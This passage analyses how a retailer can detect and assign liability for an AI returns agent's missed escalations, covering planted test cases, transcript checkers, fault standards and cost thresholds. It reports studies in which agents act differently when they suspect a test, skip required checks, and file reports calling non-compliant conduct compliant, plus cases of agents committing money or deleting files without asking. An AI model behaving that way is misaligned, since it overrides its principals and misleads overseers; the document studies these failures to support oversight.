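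The figure covers only the kinds of doubtful case that somebody thought to plant. The best source of planted cases is probably old cases that the head of returns agreed were doubtful, with the names and amounts changed. For the test, the retailer has to remove her rulings on those cases from the agent's guidance, because otherwise the agent has an answer to follow and no reason to ask.

Planted cases are also less useful if the agent suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

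Some evidence suggests that an agent behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

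At OpenAI, however, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered them. This is compatible with the Fable 5.2 finding, because the line that changed that model's behaviour also hinted at what was being measured. A returns agent might escalate everything if it suspects a test of caution, or nothing if it suspects a test of efficiency.

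The retailer can check for this by comparing the agent's recall on planted cases with its estimated recall on ordinary decisions. If the agent escalates 90% of the planted cases but, based on sampling, only about 60% of the ordinary cases it should escalate, either it recognizes the planted cases or they are too easy.

### Complaints and reversals

The retailer doesn't have to search for complaints, and a single one can lead it to many missed escalations. When the customer with the jacket complains and the head of returns rules in her favour, the retailer can search for every other refusal that depended on the meaning of "unused".

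Complaints are nearly useless as a measure of how many escalations an agent misses. Suppose the agent refused refunds to half of the 980 customers whose cases it should have escalated, and gave refunds to the other half. If 2% of the 490 it refused complained, the retailer would hear from about 10 people. It would hear from none of the 490 who received a refund, though the agent had no authority to decide their cases either. Complaints also come disproportionately from people who have the time and confidence to complain and who bought an expensive jacket.

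Reversals, where staff change the agent's decision, are somewhat better evidence. But a reversal shows that the decision was wrong, not necessarily that the agent should have escalated the question, and a decision that staff confirm may have been a lucky guess. Whoever handles complaints should therefore record separately whether the answer was wrong and whether the agent should have escalated.

### Checking whether the agent looked

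Software can read every transcript, which no human reviewer can. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find cases where an agent got the right result by luck. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a flight she says she booked that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date. Because the customer told the truth, the result is right and the agent gets full marks on an ordinary test.

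Their method has three steps:

1. A language model turns the written policy into short programs that check whether an action is allowed.
2. Whenever the agent changed something in the database, the software runs the relevant program and notes which facts it needs.
3. It then searches the earlier part of the transcript to see whether the agent had obtained those facts, by any route. The customer's word does not count.

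IBM researchers ran six models through 50 airline tasks four times each. Of the runs in which the agent changed something, 8% to 17% reached the right result without a required check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar measure to single actions instead of whole runs. In runs that passed, a standard agent had skipped a required check before 25% of its changes in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks.

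The detector's accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the search program. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the program that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote matched those labels perfectly. GPT-5.1-Codex's program also caught every near-miss, but more than half the runs it flagged were false alarms. A company that had not labelled any runs would not have known which program to trust.

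This technique catches an agent that fails to look something up, but not one that looks everything up and misreads the rule, because the checking program has its own reading of the rule built in. If the program treats a tried-on jacket as used, it will pass every refusal based on that strict reading. *Soteria* (2026), for example, classes one airline run as a violation because the agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. But Cao lists the clause on business flights as ambiguous, since it does not specify whether the passenger must have booked business class originally.

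### Checking whether the agent should have escalated

Other tools examine the agent's conduct more broadly. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks whole transcripts against them. In October 2026, Mazza and Levi's *SCOPE* tested whether checkers could tell if a customer-service agent had escalated exactly when a rule required it. The rule was that the agent must hand over to a human once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording.

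SCOPE breaks such a rule into narrow questions that a cheap model can answer, and ordinary code combines the answers. On the escalation dialogues the results were:

| Checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, given the whole rule | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano with SCOPE | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-nano with AFlow, a rival method | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with SCOPE | 91% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning at length about the whole rule | 89% |
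| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning about the whole rule | 78% |

Counting repeated requests is much easier than judging whether a rule has a second plausible reading, so these figures probably overstate how well any checker would find missed escalations. SCOPE also learns from examples labelled by a stronger model. If that model misreads the policy, SCOPE will consistently repeat the misreading.

The retailer could not count its missed escalations from a checker's flags, even if the checker were 91% accurate. A checker that was right 91% of the time about both the 980 missed escalations and the 97,020 decisions the agent properly made alone would flag 892 real misses and 8,732 false alarms. Only about 9% of the flagged decisions would be misses, but that is still about nine times the rate in a random sample, so they would be a good high-risk group for a human to sample from.

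In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), agents often carried out a required check, acted against its result, and then wrote detailed reports that described their conduct as compliant. A checker that relies on the agent's report, or only confirms that the required check took place, will pass these runs.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but still break the policy as a whole. Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for refunds above €500, and the agent pays six refunds of €90 on one order, each within the limit. Whether the limit applies per item or per order is a question for the policy owner, but a checker that looks at one payment at a time will never detect it.

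Sometimes the agent cannot see the fact that determines whether an action breaks the policy. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), each model broke the policy in at least 54 of 60 risky cases of this kind. A reviewer with wider access could find such violations, but should not automatically count them as missed escalations, because if nothing in the agent's documents hinted at a problem, the fault lies in what the company let it see.

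### Testing the checks against each other

A company also needs to know what its checks miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor for cheating by AI agents and ran it on examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. It treated the monitor's results as a lower bound. The retailer could test its checks in the same way on the misses from its random sample, though three would be far too few.

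Comparing the results of two methods can also help estimate how many missed escalations neither has found. Suppose reruns uncover 300 missed escalations, a transcript checker uncovers 400, and 200 appear on both lists. The checker found two thirds of the misses that the reruns found. If it finds two thirds of all misses, there are about 600 in total (300 × 400 / 200), of which the retailer has found 500. This calculation assumes that the two methods fail independently. In practice, both are better at finding conspicuous doubts, and if the same models do the rerunning and the checking, they probably overlook some of the same cases, so the true total is likely higher than 600.

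## Which fault standard to apply to a missed escalation

Suppose the retailer's checks have found 500 missed escalations. Some cost a customer the price of a jacket, and others cost nobody anything. In some the agent overlooked a second reading, and in others it saw one and guessed. A fault standard determines how bad such a failure must be before someone is liable for it. The retailer, or a court, could choose among five:

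| Standard | When someone is liable |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | The agent decided alone and its reading caused a loss, however careful everyone was. |
| Negligence | A reasonable agent, or a reasonable company using one, would have asked. |
| Serious breach | The failure was manifest and hard to excuse, as EU law requires before a state pays damages. |
| Deliberate disregard | The agent, or a person responsible for it, saw real doubt and went ahead. |
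| Missing record | The agent had to write a decision record and did not, whatever the outcome. |

### Arguments for and against each standard

**Strict liability** is the easiest standard for customers, who can't see how the agent works. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that when companies use opaque AI systems at scale, proving a particular careless act may be unrealistic, even if the harm was foreseeable. They would put the risk on the enterprise, for example through compulsory insurance or a pooled compensation fund. A careful retailer would then pay as much for each error as a careless one, which seems unfair and might put companies off using agents, but it would pay less in total because it makes fewer errors. The unfairness is also small on a returns desk, where most of what the retailer pays is money it owed the customer anyway.

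Under **negligence**, a company that took sensible precautions is not liable. The usual test, as Lawfare explains, is what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Some scholars express it as a formula, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives as P × L > B, meaning that running a risk is negligent if the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L) exceeds the benefit of running it (B). For a missed escalation, B should count only the benefit of not asking, and not asking about a jacket saves just one question. Developers would be making the wrong comparison if they argued that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small beside their benefits.

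Proof is a bigger problem for negligence, because the customer has to show carelessness inside a system she can't inspect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If an accident ordinarily happens only when someone in the defendant's position was negligent, the court presumes carelessness and the defendant must show it took care. This could help in the photo service case, where the agent deleted a customer's family pictures without asking. It would help less in the jacket case, since even a carefully designed agent will sometimes miss a second reading of "unused".

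Under a **serious breach** standard, companies and their staff are not liable for honest mistakes. But a missed escalation always concerns a doubtful question, and doubt makes a wrong answer excusable, which is why Professor Köbler's claim failed. A retailer that compensated customers only for serious breaches would pay almost nobody whose case its agent should have escalated. The Court of Justice of the European Union reduced this problem in September 2026 by treating the Portuguese court's failure to refer as itself a sign of a serious breach. A company could do the same, for example when an agent decides a question that it knows is already waiting for the head of returns, but this would still cover few cases.

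Liability for **deliberate disregard** covers only the worst conduct. If it depended on what the agent had noticed, the main evidence would be the agent's written reasoning, and a company could protect itself by training the agent not to express doubt. The standard works better when applied to people. A manager who reads that the agent misses 40% of the questions it should escalate, and leaves it running unchanged, has disregarded a known risk, and the company's emails may prove that the manager knew. Gervais and Nay would reserve criminal law for conduct of this kind, where somebody knowingly exposes others to substantial and unjustifiable danger.

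A penalty for a **missing record** is the simplest to enforce, because software can check whether an entry exists. It also applies to lucky guesses. US law has a similar doctrine, negligence per se, under which breaking a statutory rule, such as a traffic law, is itself proof of carelessness. An agent could avoid the penalty by writing boilerplate, so the retailer should treat an entry that would fit any return as missing. But the penalty doesn't cover a silent missed escalation over a term that nobody had flagged, because the agent had no duty to write a record.

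### What replaces intent and excusable error

Two of these standards depend on ideas that fit people better than models. Deliberate disregard requires that someone knew of the doubt, and whether a breach is serious depends partly on whether the mistake was excusable.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, explain that the law sometimes makes liability depend on a person's actual state of mind, mainly to protect liberty and to avoid deterring innocent or valuable conduct. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that rule, fear of being sued might silence honest critics. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not fear being sued.

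Ayres and Balkin offer two replacements. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and it can hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard of care. They add that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. A retailer is therefore careless if it lets its AI agent refuse the jacket without asking when a shop assistant would be careless to do the same.

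Gervais and Nay argue that courts have long decided what people intended without looking into their minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he was joking, and the court held him to what his words and conduct had conveyed. They propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far it acts on its own initiative;
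- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky or sensitive the setting is.

A returns agent that answers every objection with a new argument for refusal would show considerable persistence. Under this approach, its conduct counts against the humans who built or used it. Gervais and Nay reject blaming the system itself, which nobody can punish or deter.

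*How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the law will have to give AI agents incentives of their own, because an agent may still do harm in pursuit of its goals when people have trained and instructed it with due care. The argument assumes agents with stable goals that their principals can't predict. It may become important for agents that run for months with their own memory and funds, but it has little bearing on a returns agent whose conduct the retailer can change with a new instruction.

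Excusable error also needs a substitute, which could be a test of whether the model could detect the ambiguity. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites proposals by the legal scholars Selbst and Chagal-Feferkorn to judge foreseeability partly by what an algorithm itself could predict. The retailer could give the model its policy and ask, in 100 separate runs, whether "unused" has a second reasonable reading when a customer has only tried a jacket on. If the model finds one 95 times, it could detect the ambiguity, and the retailer should have set it up to look. The retailer should also ask the same question about the muddy jacket, because a model told to look for ambiguity may find it everywhere.

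Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a statistical substitute. An algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI together, who do the same kind of thing. Suppose that shops' staff wrongly refuse two refunds in every 1,000 returns, and their AI agents one:

| Returns handled by staff | Returns handled by AI agents | Combined rate of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
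| 60,000 | 40,000 | 1.6 per 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 1.1 per 1,000 |

If an agent wrongly refuses 1.2 refunds per 1,000, it meets the standard at first but fails it once AI agents handle most returns. The standard therefore rises as agents improve and spread, which Diamantis considers an advantage.

Diamantis's standard also avoids a problem Kolt finds in agency law, which expects more from an agent with special skills. If the law held specialized AI agents to a higher standard than general ones, the best-resourced developers might avoid building specialized agents. Diamantis compares everyone who does the same work, so a general model isn't held to a lower standard for being general.

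The test has two gaps when applied to missed escalations. It counts only injuries, so it ignores cases where the agent should have escalated but happened to guess right. The retailer could fix that by counting missed escalations per 100 doubtful questions. The second gap is more serious. An agent can beat the combined rate and still make mistakes that one more line in its instructions would have prevented, and a good average does not excuse leaving out that line.

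### The Reasonable Agent Standard

*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) examines how developers built an agent rather than the agent's state of mind. It starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people acting together, in which their plans fit together, they adjust to each other's actions, and each knows the joint plan. Yao claims only that users often treat AI agents as if they cooperated in this sense, not that the agents do. Under the Reasonable Agent Standard, an agent's developer has taken reasonable care if the agent's interface and architecture enforce the norms of such joint planning.

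One of Yao's examples, from a *New York Times* report, is a missed escalation. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorized the agent to pursue access to Davos but had not specified what it could promise in return, and the agent would have had to wait until morning to ask him.

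The standard has four parts. The last column applies them to the returns agent:

| Design duty | What the agent must do | At the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Get approval before any step that is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences | Ask before destroying a returned item |
| Transparency | Show its sources and its uncertainty when people may rely on what it tells them | Tell the customer that the policy does not define "unused" |
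| Grounding | Check during long or sensitive tasks that it is still doing what the user wanted | Confirm that she wants a refund before arranging an exchange |
| Logging | Keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals | Keep the conversation and the policy as it stood that day |

A court can check most of this from the agent's code, logs and interface, without judging whether a particular answer was reasonable. If logs are missing or self-serving, Yao would let the court hold that against whoever controlled the logging, or require that party to prove its case. A user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode may share the blame, but not for every legally significant act that follows. If an agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

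Programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some actions. Yao observes that these checks respond to technical risks, such as running a command, and wants similar ones for financial commitments or published accusations.

Yao's confirmation duty needs a further trigger for company rules, because it depends on the stakes of an action and not on doubt about a rule. Refusing the jacket affects an outsider, so a strict reading would require approval for every refusal. If the retailer treated €80 as too minor, no refusal would need approval. Either way, the need for approval would not depend on whether the policy was unclear. A different person would also have to confirm. Heyneman could settle what his own instruction meant, but here the agent has to ask the head of returns, because the customer cannot settle what the retailer's policy means.

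An agent could also have all four features and still miss most of the questions it should escalate, if unclear wording rarely triggers its checks. A court or company should therefore look at the agent's measured recall as well as its design. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard against the outcomes of court cases, and that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading.

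### The price of a question

For the next example, suppose that each question to the head of returns costs €4 of her time and the customer's. A wrong reading costs €60 on average, counting losses to the customer and the retailer. If the agent decides alone, the expected cost is €60 times the chance that it is wrong. The two costs are equal when

chance of error = 4 / 60 = 6.7%

so asking pays whenever the chance of error is higher. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) puts the same rule in terms of confidence. An agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error), here 93.3%. This is also what the negligence formula gives if B is the €4 saved by not asking.

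The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will decide alone at an expected cost of €12, when asking would have cost €4. The retailer can test whether the agent uses the wrong threshold by telling it how accurate it is on a set of cases and finding the stated accuracy at which it escalates half of them. If that accuracy is 80%, the agent is behaving as though an error cost only €20, five times as much as a question.

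*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also accounts for how likely the person or system asked is to be right. If a deputy answers for the head of returns and gets 5% of questions wrong, asking costs €4 plus an expected €3 for the deputy's errors, so the agent should ask only if its own chance of error exceeds 11.7%.

Both formulas treat each case separately, which understates the value of asking about a rule. If the agent would apply its reading of "unused" to the next 100 customers, a wrong reading costs €6,000, so a reusable €4 answer is worth getting if the chance of error is above 0.07%. When a question of interpretation will come up again, the agent should almost always ask the first time.

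### How large the penalty should be

Now suppose that an outside contractor configures the agent. Its contract makes it pay the €4 for each question and a penalty for each wrong reading that the retailer discovers. If the retailer discovers all of them, a €60 penalty gives the contractor the right incentive. If it discovers a quarter, a €60 penalty costs the contractor an average of only €15 per error, and asking pays for the contractor only when the chance of error exceeds 26.7%. To restore the 6.7% threshold, the penalty has to be €240:

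€240 × 1/4 = €60

The customer still needs compensation only for her actual loss. The larger amount is meant to influence the contractor, so the contract should keep the penalty separate from her compensation. Better detection also reduces the amount needed. If the retailer found half of the errors, €120 would be enough.

A single penalty fails if some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose wrong refusals and wrong refunds are equally common, but the retailer discovers 45% of the refusals, because customers complain, and only 5% of the refunds. It still finds a quarter of the errors overall. With a €240 penalty, a wrong refusal costs the contractor €108 on average and a wrong refund €12. The contractor will want the agent to ask before refusing a refund if the chance of error is above 3.7%, but to ask before paying one only if the chance is above 33%. Doubtful cases will therefore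 tend to end in refunds, even though nobody decided they should. The retailer can avoid this by basing penalties on random samples or planted cases, where discovery does not depend on complaints.

Penalizing missed escalations alone creates the opposite problem. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, distinguishes four outcomes, including a needless review of an answer that was already correct. With the figures used here, they are:

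| | The agent's reading is right | The agent's reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | No cost | €60 |
| The agent asks | €4 for a needless question | €4, and no error |

A contractor that pays for missed escalations but not for questions has every reason to make the agent ask about everything. Take 1,000 returns, of which 20 raise a doubtful question, and assume that the agent would get half of those 20 wrong and none of the others:

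| What the agent does | Cost of questions | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | €0 | €600 | €600 |
| Asks about the 20 doubtful returns | €80 | €0 | €80 |
| Asks about every return | €4,000 | €0 | €4,000 |

The penalty was meant to prevent errors costing €600, but it leads the contractor to ask needless questions costing €3,920. Charging the contractor €4 for every question removes the incentive to ask them, and nobody has to argue afterwards about which questions were needless.

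Inside the company, these amounts should be scores, not charges to departments. A developer can use the same scores in training. It doesn't need to increase the ratio of 60 to 4, because it knows the answers to its training cases and so finds every error.

### What human help achieved at Alibaba

The €4 figure is based on the assumption that a human can take over smoothly at any point. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 randomly chosen customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their simpler chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Software monitored the agent and transferred a chat to the worker if the problem exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer became frustrated. Workers could also step in on their own initiative.

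In chats that the agent was eligible to handle, average duration fell by about 15%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear change in how often customers came back about the same problem within seven days. Ratings for the supervising workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers could concentrate on them.

To see when human help worked, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that humans had handled throughout. The differences from those human chats were:

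| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

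Workers who took over a technical problem did as well as if they had handled the whole chat, though it took longer. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. Those handovers came later in the chat, and the workers then put in less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and were less likely to offer explanations or follow up unprompted.

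The comparison probably exaggerates the damage. Wang and colleagues matched chats partly on the tone of the customer's first message, but every customer in one group later became frustrated, while many of their matches presumably never did. Only the workers were randomly assigned, not the types of escalation. Only about one chat in six received a rating, and the AI agent dates from 2024. The experiment also concerned customer service problems in general, not doubtful rules.

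Even so, it suggests that the cost of a question depends on when the agent asks. Suppose an error costs €60, and a late question costs €6 and prevents only half of the errors. Asking late is then worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 20% (6 / 30). An agent that notices a 10% risk late in the conversation may be right not to ask then, although it should have asked at the start. A fault standard based only on whether the agent escalated would miss this difference. A negligence standard can account for it, because a reasonable agent would have asked earlier.

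### Five hard cases

In these invented cases, the head of returns later decides that the customer was entitled to a refund. The agent refused it in all but the fourth:

| Case | Strict liability | Negligence | Serious breach | Deliberate disregard | Missing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never noticed the doubt | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No | Only if a record was due |
| It recorded good reasons and was wrong | Yes | Depends on the risk | No | Probably not | No |
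| It refused a customer's request to ask | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Only if it recorded no reasons |
| It guessed and was right | No loss | Careless, but no loss | No loss | No loss | Yes, if it wrote none |
| The later ruling surprised everyone | Yes | No | No | No | No |

**The agent never noticed the doubt.** It refuses to take back the jacket that the customer tried on and lists no other reading of "unused". Deliberate disregard fails as a standard here, because nothing shows that the agent saw a question. The retailer was negligent if a reasonable retailer would have caught the problem by flagging "unused" or testing the agent on such cases. This one probably was negligent, because a clothing retailer should expect people to try clothes on at home. The same failure could become a serious breach if the retailer had learned of it and changed nothing.

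**The agent recorded good reasons but was wrong.** A customer tries on cycling shorts at home and then asks to return them. The head of returns has ruled that trying on swimwear counts as use, for hygiene reasons. The agent cites that ruling, considers whether cycling shorts are more like trousers, and refuses the return. The head of returns later decides that they are like trousers. If a reviewer estimates from the information the agent had that the risk of error was 3%, the agent was entitled to decide and there was no missed escalation. If the estimate is 15%, the agent should have asked, however good its recorded reasons were. The customer loses the same amount in either case, so only strict liability reliably compensates her.

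The customer with the jacket writes, "Could you check with someone?" and the agent replies that there is no need. Negligence is easy to establish because the doubt was real and she had pointed it out. Deliberate disregard is harder to establish because her message does not show that the agent doubted its answer. The Air Atlantis ruling suggests that notice of the question may be enough to establish a serious breach.

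**The agent guessed and was right.** It refunds the jacket without asking, and the head of returns would have done the same, so no standard that requires a loss applies. A penalty on wrong guesses can still deter the contractor from letting the agent guess, because the contractor can't tell in advance which guesses will be right. But if half of the guesses are wrong, the retailer could instead charge €30 for every missed escalation, with the same average effect. It could then learn from twice as many cases, and the contractor's payments would depend less on luck.

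**The later ruling surprised everyone.** A customer cuts the tag off a jacket and returns it unworn. Staff have always treated garments without tags as used, and in 100 reruns the model never produces a second reading of the policy. The agent refuses the return, and the head of returns later decides that tags don't matter. The agent had no visible reason to ask, so nobody was negligent. Nor was there a serious breach, because the answer was not already apparent, whereas the Court of Justice found that it had been apparent to the Portuguese judges. The retailer can still refund this customer and others it refused for the same reason.

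### Different standards for different purposes

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose several approaches to AI liability. For them, a critical question is whether tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongs, can apply such different approaches to what looks like a single subject. A company can more easily apply different approaches because it can decide separately who gets money, whether an employee faces consequences, and how to change the agent.

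Strict liability is the best standard for compensating outsiders, at least for ordinary returns. The customer's loss is the same however the agent came to misread the rule, and arguing about fault could easily cost more than the jacket. Where a single error could cause an enormous loss, strict liability would probably require insurance, and the case for negligence is stronger.

Serious breach is the better standard for discipline within the organization, with the heaviest sanctions reserved for deliberate disregard. Ayres and Balkin's reasons for protecting honest mistakes apply to the people who configure and manage a model, though not to the model itself. A team that expects punishment for every missed escalation will make the agent ask about everything, which costs €4,000 per 1,000 returns instead of €80.

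To correct the agent, the retailer should use the negligence test without requiring a loss. Under this test, the agent was at fault if its chance of error, given the material available that day, was above 6.7%. The threshold is much lower for a question that will come up again. A lucky guess therefore counts as a failure, but an error caused by a surprising ruling does not. A penalty for missing records helps here too, because without records the retailer has fewer failures to learn from.

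The customer with the jacket would get her €80 without having to show that anyone was careless. The configuring team would not face discipline for a first miss, but it would have to add her case to its tests and show that the agent now escalates it. If the agent failed that test and the team kept it running, the next refusal would be much harder to excuse.
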